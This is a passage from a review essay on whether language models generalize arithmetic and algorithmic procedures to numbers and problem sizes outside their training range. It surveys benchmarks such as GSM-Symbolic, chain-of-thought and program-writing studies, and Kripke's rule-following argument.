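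Shrestha and colleagues also asked whether the wording of a problem makes the arithmetic harder. They took calculations that the models had got wrong at levels 1 and 2 and presented each one on its own. Llama 3.2 3B failed again on only 9% of its 1,480 level 2 errors, while GPT-4o failed again on half of its 40. The researchers conclude that models calculate less accurately when the calculation is part of a text. However, they retested only the failures. If some errors are chance slips, results will improve on a second attempt whatever the wording, so a fair comparison would also include calculations that the models had got right.

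### Which numbers are familiar to a pretrained model?

Shrestha and colleagues suspect that the models do worse because large numbers are out of distribution. They can't check this directly because most of these models don't have public training data, so the training range has to be estimated.

In public benchmarks, values below 1,000 make up 94.9% of the numbers in GSM8K, 97.8% in SVAMP (another set of word problems) and 98.0% in MATH (a set of harder competition problems). If the problems in the training data are similar, numbers above a few thousand are all about equally rare there, which would explain why logical errors rose most between levels 1 and 3.

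But benchmarks are a poor guide to the training text as a whole. News reports and encyclopedias contain many populations and prices in the millions, so seven-digit numbers are common in a pretrained model's training data, though probably rare in problems about dance classes. GSM-Ranges therefore tests such a model on unusual combinations of numbers and stories more than on values strictly outside its training range.

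Razeghi and colleagues (2022) found that models did better on test items whose terms were more common in the training data. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) cites this result as support for the view that models match patterns and do not reason. But the correlation could also arise if models use a procedure that works less reliably on rare numbers. Someone who knows long multiplication still makes fewer mistakes with 25 than with 87 because they have used 25 more often.

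In 2024, Ruis and colleagues traced models' reasoning to training documents that describe procedures. A model that learns steps from such documents could apply them to numbers that never appeared there. It might still carry out those steps best on common numbers, so this finding is consistent with the effect of frequency.

### GSM-Symbolic and its critics

Mirzadeh and colleagues made the best-known case that changing the numbers in a problem exposes a lack of reasoning. They turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and filled each with new names and numbers 50 times. Most of the 25 models they tested scored lower on the variants than on the originals. Gemma 2 9B fell from 87% to 79.1% and Phi-3.5-mini from 88% to 82.1%. Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers. The researchers hypothesized that the models try to reproduce reasoning steps from their training data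 and are "not capable of genuine logical reasoning".

Results from the strongest models support this claim less. GPT-4o scored 95% on the originals and 94.9% on the variants, and o1-mini did slightly better on the variants. A further experiment added an irrelevant clause to each problem, and some scores fell drastically. That tests whether a model can ignore information, which is a different skill from handling new numbers. Some of the clauses are also ambiguous. When a problem mentions that five of the kiwis were smaller than average, a reader may well wonder whether to count them.

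*Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, a 2025 reply by Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov on ICLR Blogposts, argues that GSM-Symbolic measures two skills together. Turning a text into operations requires reasoning, while carrying out the operations is mechanical. The template that Mirzadeh and colleagues use as their example comes from a question about 62 toys, but the total in its variants lies between 100 and 500, so the template can't produce the original question.

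Ivanova and colleagues measured how accurately two models add numbers of different lengths and used the results to estimate how number length affects accuracy on this template. By their estimate, Phi-3.5-mini would get all three operations right 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers and 86.6% with numbers closer to the original. The 4.5-point difference is not far from the model's total 5.9-point drop in GSM-Symbolic. For Llama 3 8B, the estimated difference was only 0.8 points. One template can't explain the results for all 100 templates, but it shows that a model could choose every step correctly and still lose accuracy on the variants.

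Chance also matters more than the original comparison suggests. Each model was scored on only 100 original questions. For a score of 88 out of 100, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 80% to 93%, which includes the 82.1% that Phi-3.5-mini scored on the variants. Mirzadeh and colleagues found most of the drops significant using a different statistical test. In a later version of their study, they accept that the drops are not significant under the assumptions of Ivanova and colleagues.

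#### A second look at 20 models

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models and accounted for the fact that variants of the same question tend to be similarly difficult. Only 8 models showed a significant change in accuracy, even before any correction for the number of models tested. With 20 tests at the usual threshold, about one would be significant by chance alone.

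They also confirmed that the variants contain larger numbers than the originals, which Mirzadeh and colleagues had considered unimportant. To measure the effect, Długosz and colleagues added up the logarithms of all the whole numbers n in a question:

γ = Σ log₁₀ n.

In the problem about Judy's dance classes, γ is about 4.0 in the original and 16.3 in the level 6 version. γ shifts much less in GSM-Symbolic, but a higher γ was still associated with lower accuracy in four of the eight models. When the analysis included γ, the difference in accuracy between the original problems and their variants was no longer significant in half of the models.

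Długosz and colleagues then had the models write a program for each problem and ran the programs on a computer. The size of the numbers no longer had a significant effect, which suggests that larger numbers had mainly affected the arithmetic. For two models, Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, the only explanation they found for the drop in accuracy was patterns learned in training. But the drop disappeared under every other form of prompt, so it may have been a reaction to the prompt's format.

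These results weaken the case against the models but don't prove that they reason. An effect of a few points can easily fail to reach significance with only 100 templates. All 20 models have fewer than 30 billion parameters, and none is recent.

### Changing the steps and keeping the numbers small

A model that has memorized a sequence of steps should make mistakes when the steps change slightly, even if the numbers are easy. *Evaluating the Generalization Capabilities of Large Language Models on Code Reasoning* (Yang, Vasilakis and colleagues, 2025) tested this by asking ten models to predict the output of short Python programs for given inputs.

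The researchers then changed one detail of each program, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus sign. A program that returns a + b gives 3 for the inputs 1 and 2. After the change, it gives −1. If a model still answers 3, it has given the original program's answer, which Yang and colleagues call "reversion". Reversion is more direct evidence of a memorized regularity than a drop in accuracy, because it shows where the wrong answer came from.

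The table shows the results for common functions such as sorting and searching a list.

| Model | Released | Original program correct | Altered program correct | Reversion on altered program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | November 2023 | 91.7% | 37.3% | 54.0% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 100% | 80.1% | 16.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 100% | 98.2% | 0.6% |
| o3-mini | January 2025 | 100% | 99.9% | 0% |

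DeepSeek-Coder evidently recognized many of the functions and gave their usual output without following the code. The two reasoning models almost never did this.

Another set of programs combined list operations at random, so they were unlikely to resemble anything in the training data. Altering these programs made no difference to accuracy, since neither version was familiar. DeepSeek-Coder got about 46% of each version right, and o3-mini about 99%. Yang and colleagues conclude that the older models behaved like pattern matchers and that the newest ones generalized well.

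Familiarity still affected the newest models. When Yang and colleagues showed o3-mini both versions of a common function and told it to choose the one it was more confident about, it picked the original 97% of the time, compared with 51% for the random programs. So o3-mini could tell familiar code from unfamiliar code, though it could follow both. But the experiment didn't test large values. The inputs to the random programs were lists of three to five numbers, all between 0 and 5.

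### Do newer models still depend on the numbers?

Two studies from 2026 tested newer models on changed numbers, but neither used numbers far outside the original range. In *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*, Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026) used software to rewrite problems with other small numbers. In one original problem, Natalia sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May, for a total of 72. In the new version, she sells 30 in April and a fifth as many in May, for a total of 36.

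On 732 rewritten GSM8K problems, Gemma 4 31B scored 74.2%, DeepSeek-R1 70B 80.6% and GPT-OSS 120B 87.8%. Barker and colleagues report these scores as drops of 25.8, 19.4 and 12.2 percentage points from 100%, because they rewrote only questions that GPT-OSS had solved. But Gemma 4 had solved only 81% of the original GSM8K questions and DeepSeek-R1 83%, so their real drops are almost certainly smaller. GPT-OSS's drop might be smaller too, because it could have missed some of the unchanged questions on a second attempt.

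Some of the apparent failures may be faults in the test. Only 39% of the GSM8K questions passed the automatic checks, and Barker and colleagues acknowledge that some faulty rewrites may have passed too. They add that some models' long answers may have been cut off or hard to read automatically. On two sets of simpler problems, all three models solved between 97% and 100% of the rewritten versions, so new numbers alone have little effect on these models' accuracy. The lower scores on GSM8K must be at least partly due to its longer and more varied texts, which are harder both for a model to solve and for software to rewrite.

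For *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) took 100 introductions to Wikipedia articles on famous subjects and made versions with invented names, numbers and dates. Fifteen people reviewed the templates and questions. All nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, were less accurate on reasoning questions about the invented versions than about the originals. On questions that required arithmetic, accuracy fell significantly for six of the nine, by 4.7 to 7.2 percentage points.

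The models seldom answered with the real-world fact, so they were not simply recalling it the way DeepSeek-Coder did with familiar functions. Unfamiliar content seems to have made their reasoning somewhat less reliable. The new numbers stayed close to the real ones and changed together with the names, so the study can't show how larger numbers would affect the models. It suggests that even a model from 2026 doesn't treat the content of a problem as interchangeable, the way a general procedure would.

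The effect of number size, by contrast, appears to shrink as models improve. In GSM-Ranges it was largest for a model with 2 billion parameters, close to zero for GPT-4o and undetectable for o3-mini. GPT-4o made logical errors on 5% to 7% of the problems, depending on the level, and o3-mini on 4% to 6%. On the original GSM8K questions, their rates were 4% and 5% respectively. Neither model's rate rose steadily as the numbers grew, so most of these errors probably have a cause other than number size. There seems to be no published rerun on models from 2026, but they would probably do at least as well as o3-mini on the same problems.

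## Does writing out the steps, or writing a program, make the procedure general?

Written reasoning lets a model take as many steps as a problem needs, even though the number of layers in a forward pass is fixed. Each pass then only has to produce the next small result, such as the sum of two digits.

### A long addition in small steps

To add 4,812 and 7,356, a model that has learned addition from numbers up to 999 could write one line per column, starting from the right and copying the digits it has yet to add.

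| Digits left | Column sum | New carry | Answer so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4812 and 7356 | 2 + 6 + 0 = 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 481 and 735 | 1 + 5 + 0 = 6 | 0 | 68 |
| 48 and 73 | 8 + 3 + 0 = 11 | 1 | 168 |
| 4 and 7 | 4 + 7 + 1 = 12 | 1 | 12168 |

The whole sum is outside the training range, but each column sum is within it, because sums of three-digit numbers already include every combination of two digits and a carry.

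Writing out a step also makes its result definite. Inside the network, a carry may exist only as a noisy estimate, but once the model writes a 1, every later pass receives exactly 1 as input. A wrong digit is passed on just as exactly, and later steps build on the error.

The written text still goes outside the training range in other ways. The model has to copy numbers with more digits than any in training, write more lines and find its place in a longer text. With this layout, the first column of the table contains n(n + 1) digits for two n-digit numbers. That is 12 for three-digit numbers, 20 for four-digit numbers and 10,100 for 100-digit numbers. Written steps therefore make a procedure general only if the model can still copy accurately and keep track of its place at the new length.

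### Scratchpads and algorithmic prompts

In *Show Your Work* (2021), Nye and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write intermediate results in a "scratchpad" before answering, which greatly improved the models' accuracy on multi-step calculations. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues got similar benefits without further training by putting worked examples in the prompt.

A worked example can leave the rule ambiguous. In 182 + 376, only the tens produce a carry, so a model could learn that the tens always produce one. Zhou, Nova and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching Algorithmic Reasoning via In-context Learning*, tried to prevent such mistakes with "algorithmic prompts", which spell out every operation and the reason for each carry. The prompts also have the model copy the remaining digits at each step, as in the table, so that it always works on the last digit rather than having to find,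 say, the seventh.

After seeing three worked additions with answers of up to five digits, Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, solved additions with answers of up to 19 digits almost perfectly. Beyond that length, it began to run out of room for its text. When it was given plain examples, ordinary chains of thought or instructions alone, its accuracy fell as the answers got longer.

Codex had certainly seen the school method in training, so it might have ignored the details of the prompt. Zhou and colleagues tested this by putting mistakes in the worked examples. Mistakes in a minority of the steps reduced accuracy only a little, but the same kind of mistake in every step reduced it to almost zero. Every correct answer had correct intermediate steps. The model was evidently using the steps it wrote, at least in these sums.

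Training on written steps does not guarantee the same success. For *Re-Tuning* (2024), Pasewark, Montgomery and colleagues fine-tuned two Llama models on additions of up to 15 digits. The versions trained to write a scratchpad got every longer addition wrong, while versions trained to give only the answer still solved some sums of up to 20 digits.

Errors in keeping track of position seem to explain much of this. In another task, the models had learned to work backwards through lists of at most five numbers. Given a list of seven, a scratchpad model started at position 5 instead of position 6 (counting from zero) and never recovered. Both position numbers were outside the training range.

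Pasewark and colleagues then let the model hand part of a problem to a fresh copy of itself. To add 1234 and 5678, the model passes 234 + 678 to a copy, which passes 34 + 78 to the next, and the last copy adds 4 and 8. Each copy then returns its answer to the one before it, which adds the next column. Each copy's context leaves out the others' working, so it stays short. Accuracy remained above 90% up to about 40 digits and was still near 50% at 60. Most of the errors came from copying long numbers into the next request, a step that still gets longer as the problem grows.

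The training data had to include enough short sums. Random sampling produces mostly long ones, because there are so many more of them. The model solved 69% of 50-digit additions when trained with extra short sums, but none when trained with the same number of randomly sampled sums.

#### Perfect steps that fail when repeated

A model can get every step right in training and still be unable to repeat the step on a larger problem. Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, showed this with binary multiplication. Each cell of a grid holds the product of one digit from each number. At every step, values move one cell diagonally towards the first column, where carries pass from each cell to the next. Each cell needs information only from its neighbours.

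Wei trained several kinds of network to predict the next state of such grids for numbers of 2 to 6 bits, and all of them learned to do so perfectly. A cellular automaton with 321 parameters, which applies one small rule to every cell's neighbourhood, was then tested on 4,096-bit numbers. It multiplied every tested pair correctly by repeating its step about 4,100 times. The transformers failed on numbers longer than those in training. Wei attributes this to softmax, whose weights depend on the number of cells.

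The automaton rounds every cell to a whole number after each step, so small errors can't build up. Written tokens have the same advantage. But the automaton also updates each cell using only neighbouring cells, so each update takes the same amount of input however large the grid is. A transformer that reads its own output lacks this protection, because its input grows as it writes.

### Two studies that found a collapse

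*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) argues that written reasoning reproduces patterns from training and works only on problems like those the model was trained on. The researchers trained language models from scratch on artificial tasks, such as shifting letters along the alphabet, then tested them on problems with a different task, length or format. The models' written reasoning failed on problems outside the training distribution.

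These experiments allow precise control over the training data, which is impossible with a commercial model, but they also give the models very little to learn from. If a network is trained only on one narrow set of problems, its training data contains no evidence that their length or format can vary. Codex, by contrast, was trained on a great deal of other text before it extended five-digit additions to 19 digits. The experiments are good evidence that writing out steps does not by itself make a procedure general, but they are weaker evidence about models with broad training.

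In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested models that reason before answering, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. They used four kinds of puzzle that can be made larger step by step, one of which was the Tower of Hanoi. Accuracy was high on small puzzles and fell to zero on large ones. Near the size at which accuracy collapsed, the models began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi did not help much, which suggests that the models had trouble carrying out the steps as well as finding them.

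Lawsen (2025) objected in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that some of the failures came from flaws in the test. In another puzzle, pairs of people have to cross a river in a boat. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people, the puzzle has no solution, yet the test counted the models' answers as wrong. Lawsen also argued that the models could not list all the moves of the larger Tower of Hanoi puzzles within their output limits. When asked, they could write a program that prints the moves for 15 disks.

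The objection about the river puzzle is correct, but the one about output limits explains only part of the collapse. At ten tokens per move, the 32,767 moves for 15 disks take over 300,000 tokens, far more than the models could write. The 1,023 moves for ten disks take only about 10,000. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the tests and found that a model still had trouble with about eight disks, even when it was allowed to solve the puzzle in parts. The model solved river puzzles with more than 100 pairs when a solution existed.

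Occasional slips could also contribute to the collapse. A model that follows the right procedure but errs on 0.1% of moves would complete all 1,023 moves correctly 36% of the time, and all 32,767 moves almost never.

### Long runs of small steps

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested how well models carry out steps when they don't have to plan or know any facts. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then told them which words to look up so they could add those words' numbers to a running total. The numbers stayed small, so only the count of steps grew.

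Larger models kept the total correct for many more steps than smaller ones, even when the smaller ones were almost perfect on the first step. Small gains in accuracy per step have a large effect over many steps. If errors are independent, a model with 99% accuracy per step has about a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without an error, and raising its accuracy to 99.9% extends that to 693 steps.

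However, the models' errors depended on earlier ones. When Sinha and colleagues put wrong totals into the earlier text, the models made more new errors in later steps, and larger models were no less affected. This could help explain why the risk of error per step rises with the length of a problem, as Hou and colleagues found. Wrong totals did not have this effect on models that reasoned before each answer. GPT-5 carried out more than 1,000 steps in a single reply, and Claude 4 Sonnet carried out 432.

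Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) took the idea of small steps further in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. They had a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. In each call, they asked the model for a single move. The prompt contained the current positions of the disks, the previous move and the rule for choosing the next one. The calls therefore stayed about the same size, and the model never saw a long record of earlier moves.

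For each move, software sampled several answers, discarded any that were too long or badly formatted, and stopped when one answer was three votes ahead of the others. If each sample is right with probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, the right answer wins a vote that requires a lead of k with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

If p is 99.8%, the model would have almost no chance of making a million correct moves in a row without voting. When an answer needs a lead of three to win, a wrong answer wins about once in 120 million votes. The whole run would then succeed about 99% of the time, and the actual run had no errors.

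Voting corrects errors only if they are scattered, because a wrong move that the model consistently chose would win the vote. The result therefore shows that the model could apply the rule reliably in a very large number of different positions. But the researchers supplied the rule, and the model carried out the full procedure only together with ordinary software, which stored the state and controlled when the model was called.

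### Finding the steps by reinforcement learning

Developers now use reinforcement learning to train many models to reason. The model writes some steps and an answer, and training makes the choices that led to a right answer more likely, without showing the model which steps to take. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) prove when this training can produce a general step-by-step procedure in a simple case.

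The task is to follow a chain. The input lists the links of two chains in any order, then gives a starting point. For example, one chain might have the links A→B, B→C and C→D, the other P→Q, Q→R and R→S, and the starting point might be B. The right answer is then D, the end of the chain that contains B. The model may write any number of intermediate points, and it stops when it writes D or S. If a widely accepted conjecture about circuits is true, no transformer of fixed depth can solve this task for chains of every length in a single forward pass.

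A model can earn the reward inefficiently, by wandering back and forth along the right chain for thousands of steps until it happens to reach the end. Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that training still leads the model to walk straight to the end if enough training examples start near the end.

The reason is that long walks from an untrained model give almost no useful feedback. Sooner or later the model jumps to an unrelated point, after which it is equally likely to finish on either chain. Let h be the chance of such a jump during the walk and g the chance of a right answer without one. The overall chance of a right answer is then

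(1 − h) · g + h/2.

If each step has a 10% risk of a jump, a 3-step walk avoids jumps 73% of the time, but a 50-step walk does so only 0.5% of the time. Moving forward clearly affects the chance of success on the short walk. On the long walk, that chance is close to one half whatever the model does at each link, so the model can't learn from the reward which way to go.

Suppose a share c of the examples start within a fixed distance of the end, and the rest start far away. After a training time on the order of n²/(cε²), where n is the length of the chains, every step the model writes is right with probability at least 1 − ε. This holds for every starting point, including distances absent from training. If all the examples start far from the end, the model barely changes for a time that grows exponentially with n.

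The theorem covers a one-layer transformer without softmax that is already slightly biased toward moving forward. The names of the points and the length of the chains stay the same between training and testing. The result therefore shows generalization to different numbers of steps, but it doesn't cover new symbols or longer inputs.

Ran-Milo and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B, an ordinary language model, to solve systems of equations in which one variable depends on others. They graded each problem's difficulty by how much reasoning it required and tested the model on level 15 problems.

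| Training problems | Accuracy at level 15 |
|---|---|
| level 15 only | 52.9% |
| levels 1 to 15 | 96.2% |
| levels 1 to 10 | 91.6% |

The model that never trained on level 15 did far better than the one trained only on level 15. On a simpler version of the task, the researchers used a language model to check 100 correct solutions, and 98 traced the chain of variables back and then calculated forward along it. Training on only very easy problems failed, although the theorem allows it to succeed for the chain task. It is still unknown how wide a mixture a real model needs.

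### Training on the intermediate states

Researchers can also show a model the correct intermediate results, which gives it more guidance than a reward for the final answer. Ben Slama and Armetta (2026), in *Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution*, taught Llama 3.2 3B to multiply four- to six-digit numbers by a single digit. Their method, LLM-DAL, first trains the model on four small tasks: multiplying two digits, adding a carry, finding a digit by its position and attaching a digit to the left of a number. It then trains the model on complete calculations written out in words.

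The model learned each small task to at least 99% accuracy but got only 42.1% of the complete multiplications right, compared with 13.5% when it was not first trained on the small tasks. If its errors on the small tasks were independent and no more frequent in a full calculation, it should have solved about 91% of five-digit multiplications. Most of the failures must therefore come from combining the steps, or from forgetting some of them during the last stage of training. The test numbers also had the same lengths as the training numbers, so the improvement does not show that the procedure works outside the training range.

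Gokul and Meher (2026), in *ORION*, applied the same idea to the network's internal activity instead of its written text. Small transformers read a list of operations, such as folds of a square sheet of paper or shifts of a grid's rows and columns. During training, extra outputs had to reproduce the exact state of the paper or grid after each operation. The researchers trained the networks on one to four operations and tested them on five to eight. They also compared absolute positional encodings, which count from the start of the text, with rotary ones, which reflect the distance between tokens.

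| Position encoding | Trained on states | Folding, more operations | Grid shifts, more operations | Folding, larger sheet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| absolute | no | 2.1% | 9.3% | 17.1% |
| absolute | yes | 2.6% | 6.3% | 17.1% |
| rotary | no | 65.1% | 57.5% | 19.1% |
| rotary | yes | 66.7% | 59.8% | 19.6% |

In these results, almost all of the gain on longer lists of operations came from the rotary encoding, although the study's abstract attributes it to the training on states. In a separate comparison with larger networks, training on states did add 8 percentage points. Nothing helped much when the sheet of paper was larger. Gokul and Meher suggest that the larger sheet requires tokens that the network never learned to use, which is again a problem of unfamiliar symbols.

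### Writing the rule as a program

A program applies the same procedure to values inside and outside a model's training range. A function that returns x + 883 works for x = 5 and for x = 5,000,000, and a computer runs it without mistakes. If a model can write the right program after seeing only examples, it has found a rule that covers values it never saw.

*Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested whether a model can state a rule it has learned from isolated examples. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to predict the outputs of 19 simple functions, such as x + 14 or x divided by 3 and rounded down, for inputs from −99 to 98. Each function had a meaningless name, and no training example described a function. The researchers then asked the model to define the functions in Python, with no examples in the prompt and no written reasoning, and it defined most of them correctly.

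On average, the model saw each input-output pair about 13 times, so it could have memorized them all. But memorized pairs alone would not give it a definition, so it must have connected them to what it already knew about functions and code. It could also define functions with large constants, such as x + 883, which are less common in ordinary text. It often failed on somewhat more complicated functions that combine multiplication and addition.

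#### Recovering a rule from 200 examples

In *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2026) compared writing a program with other ways of learning a rule. Each task had 200 labelled examples and was a yes-or-no question about a string of digits, such as whether it reads the same backwards or is a prime number. In their method, a language model proposes up to five programs based on half of the examples. Software then runs each program on the other half and keeps the one with the fewest errors.

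The table shows accuracy on new strings of 100 digits, where guessing gives 50%. "Tools" means the model could run code while it worked.

| Method | Is the number of 1s odd? | The same for 10 hidden positions | Palindrome | Prime number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small pretrained models, fine-tuned (best) | 51% | 51% | 50% | 59% |
| GPT-5 answers directly, no tools | 82% | 47% | 79% | 55% |
| GPT-5 answers directly, tools | 99% | 79% | 91% | 62% |
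| GPT-5 writes a program, no tools | 100% | 50% | 50% | 53% |
| GPT-5 writes a program, tools | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When GPT-5 had tools, its programs were perfect on 10 of the 13 tasks. They did no better than guessing on a task based on SHA-256, a function designed to produce output that looks random.

Even when trained on 100,000 examples of the task with 10 hidden positions, a small transformer learned all of them but did no better than chance on new ones. In another experiment, Singhal and colleagues gave every method examples of length 10 and tested it on lengths of up to 100. The trained networks' accuracy fell to about 50%, while some of the programs worked equally well at every length.

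A program that guesses has practically no chance of passing the check on 100 further examples. But a program that is right on 99% of inputs would make no mistakes on those examples 37% of the time, so the check is weaker evidence that a program is exactly right. For these tasks, the separate test on 10,000 strings removes most of that doubt.

GPT-5 did much worse without tools, writing a perfect program for only one of the 13 tasks, even though software outside the model ran the final program in every case. Much of the search therefore depended on testing ideas by computer. The model also drew heavily on earlier knowledge. In one recorded attempt at the prime number task, it began with simple rules about digits and ended with the Miller–Rabin test, a standard method from number theory. It recognized a known rule that fitted the examples, so it did not have to invent one.

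#### One language in training, nine in the test

If a model has learned a procedure and not just a particular text, it should be able to write the procedure in another programming language. In *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations*, Christensen, Ray and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on nine Python examples of an algorithm with an invented name. One such name, "vantril", means the number of different digits in a number, so the vantril of 7,377 is 2. They then asked the models to write the algorithm in nine other languages, including Java, Rust and Haskell.

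The capable models wrote correct versions of each algorithm in more than one, but not all, of the other languages. Pythia, an older model with little training on code, learned the algorithms in Python but could not write them in any other language.

In a further experiment, Christensen and colleagues looked for the algorithm inside the models. They showed a model a program, copied the internal activity that followed it, and inserted that activity into a prompt that contained no program and asked for one in a different language. The model then wrote a working program in 84% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the algorithm. These figures include only cases where the activity had already proved sufficient without access to the original program. For one model and algorithm, only 13 of 90 cases met this condition.

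Three of the four models never or almost never reproduced the original program word for word in this situation, so the activity contained something more abstract than the program's text. That abstract content was sometimes incomplete. For example, "Kanex" adds 1 to every digit of a number before summing the digits. When the researchers averaged the activity from several languages, one model left out the added 1 and wrote a program for the plain digit sum in all ten languages. The invented names stood for combinations of familiar operations, so the models had to learn new combinations, not a new kind of procedure.

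### Does a program count as reasoning through the algorithm?

Ben Slama and Armetta argue that handing a calculation to outside software does not teach a model to carry out the algorithm. When they let a model call such software for simple tasks, the model often reached 100% accuracy, but it did none of the multiplication itself. By the same argument, Gemini 2.5 Pro's high scores with code execution are weak evidence of how well it adds without help.

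Lawsen takes the opposite view of the Tower of Hanoi, arguing that a short program that prints all 32,767 moves contains the whole procedure, and that writing out every move tests persistence and output limits more than understanding. A person who writes a correct program to sort a million names understands sorting, even though they would probably make mistakes sorting the names by hand. Singhal and colleagues make a related point about their own results. To answer yes or no for each new string, a model must apply the rule, which is a different task from finding it.

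Part of this disagreement is about which ability "reasoning" refers to. Finding a procedure, stating it and carrying it out are separate abilities, and the experiments show that a model can have one without another. In the Apple study, models had the Tower of Hanoi algorithm in their prompt and still made mistakes carrying it out. In the million-step run, a small model carried out a rule almost perfectly, one move at a time, without having to find it.

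Programs for familiar algorithms are weak evidence in this dispute because a model may remember them, as with the Tower of Hanoi, whose solution appears in many textbooks. The evidence is stronger when a model writes a correct program for a rule it has met only through examples, or applies a new algorithm in a second language. Those results are hard to explain unless the model represents the rule in some general form.

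Another experiment in *Connecting the Dots* suggests that the model may still not use the rule when it answers directly. The researchers trained GPT-3.5 on distances of at least 2,000 km between known cities and a city identified only by a code, such as "City 50337" for Paris. When asked which city it was, the models gave the right name 56% of the time on average. But their distance estimates became less accurate for cities closer than 2,000 km. The researchers suspect that the models had trouble producing distances outside the training range.

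A model can thus state the fact behind its training examples in a more general form than it can use in calculations. None of these studies did a more direct test, in which a model would infer a new rule from small numbers, write it as a program, and then work through that program on much larger numbers without executing the code, writing down every step.

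## What can success or failure outside the training range prove?

Even a model that scores perfectly on large numbers has been tested on only finitely many sums, while the rule for addition covers infinitely many. The philosopher Saul Kripke based an argument on this difference in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), and Barman and colleagues applied it to language models in October 2026.

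### Plus and quus

Suppose a person who has never added numbers as large as 57 works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic objects that the answer should be 5. In the past, the sceptic suggests, this person used "plus" for a different function, called quus:

x quus y = x + y if x and y are both below 57, and 5 otherwise.

All the person's earlier sums fit quus as well as they fit addition. Doing more sums doesn't help, because the sceptic can always set the threshold above the largest number the person has added. Remembering a general instruction, such as "count both groups together", doesn't help either. The person has used the word "count" only finitely many times, so the sceptic can reinterpret it in the same way.

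Kripke's sceptic grants the person perfect access to every fact about their own mind and past behaviour, and asks which of these facts makes it true that they meant addition. The argument therefore does not depend on gaps in anyone's knowledge, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains. Kripke calls the sceptic's suggestion "absolutely wild" but argues that none of the obvious candidate facts rules it out.

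Neural networks have learned functions like quus. For example, Shintani's small transformer wrote the carry in the hundreds place, and the predictions of Naim and colleagues' models levelled off near 30.

### Addition just past the training length

Barman and colleagues treat a model's training data as the finite record in Kripke's argument. Passing a test outside the training range only adds to that record, so in their view it can't prove that the model has the rule. They also argue that we shouldn't expect examples alone to produce rule-following, citing how sharply models' accuracy at addition drops on longer numbers.

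To show this, they fine-tuned pretrained models on sums of numbers with up to n digits and tested the models on slightly longer numbers. The table gives some of the results.

| Model | n | Method | Up to n digits | 1 or 2 digits more | 3 or 4 digits more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-135M | 6 | plain text | 94.7% | 15.9% | 0% |
| SmolLM-135M | 6 | column decoder | 99.3% | 59.3% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 15 | plain text | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0% |
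| Llama 3.2 1B | 15 | number features | 97.7% | 26.7% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 | plain text | 76.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 | number features | 98.5% | 73.4% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 | Abacus-style positions | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |

The column decoder is a separate component that has access to the aligned digits and writes the answer from the units digit upwards. With number features, the model still reads and writes text, but each number's tokens also include a signal for its value, and the model is trained on extra targets such as the carries.

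Barman and colleagues tried three more remedies on a different task, deciding whether all the numbers in a list are positive. Stating the procedure in the prompt helped Llama 3.1 70B on short and medium lists. Training small models to write down the running verdict after each number moved the collapse to longer lists. The third remedy replaced softmax with another scoring function. The six remedies often extended the range in which models succeeded, but none removed the collapse.

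Other experiments got much further. McLeish and colleagues' networks, trained from scratch with Abacus embeddings, extended from 20 digits in training to 100, and Papazov and colleagues' grid network extended from 3 to 5,000. The 34% in the last row must therefore be partly due to the set-up, such as fine-tuning a model that had already learned to read numbers in another way.

Kripke's argument can't explain the collapse. It implies that examples leave the continuation open, but not that a learner will continue wrongly. How the learner continues depends on its inductive bias, meaning whatever makes it prefer one continuation when the examples allow several. Barman and colleagues accept this for the Abacus result, which they attribute mostly to that bias.

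### Does the argument prove too much?

One objection is that a trained network is disposed to respond in a definite way to every input, including those nobody has tried, and that these dispositions settle whether it computes plus or quus. Barman and colleagues reply that the sceptic can repeat the question by asking what makes something a disposition to add rather than to "quadd".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two difficulties behind this reply. People have no disposition to answer sums that would take more than a lifetime to work out, and they are also disposed to make mistakes. Someone who always forgets to carry will answer 28 to 19 + 19. If dispositions determine which rule a person is following, that person is correctly following a rule other than addition.

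These difficulties matter less for a network with fixed weights. Anyone can run it on any sum that fits in its context, so there is a fact about which function it computes up to that limit. Its dispositions don't determine which answers it ought to give, but a researcher testing addition already knows the correct answers.

A second objection is that designers can build a bias towards the right rule into a model. Barman and colleagues answer that this doesn't give the model a general ability to learn new rules. They make the same point about the proof that transformers can, in principle, run any program.

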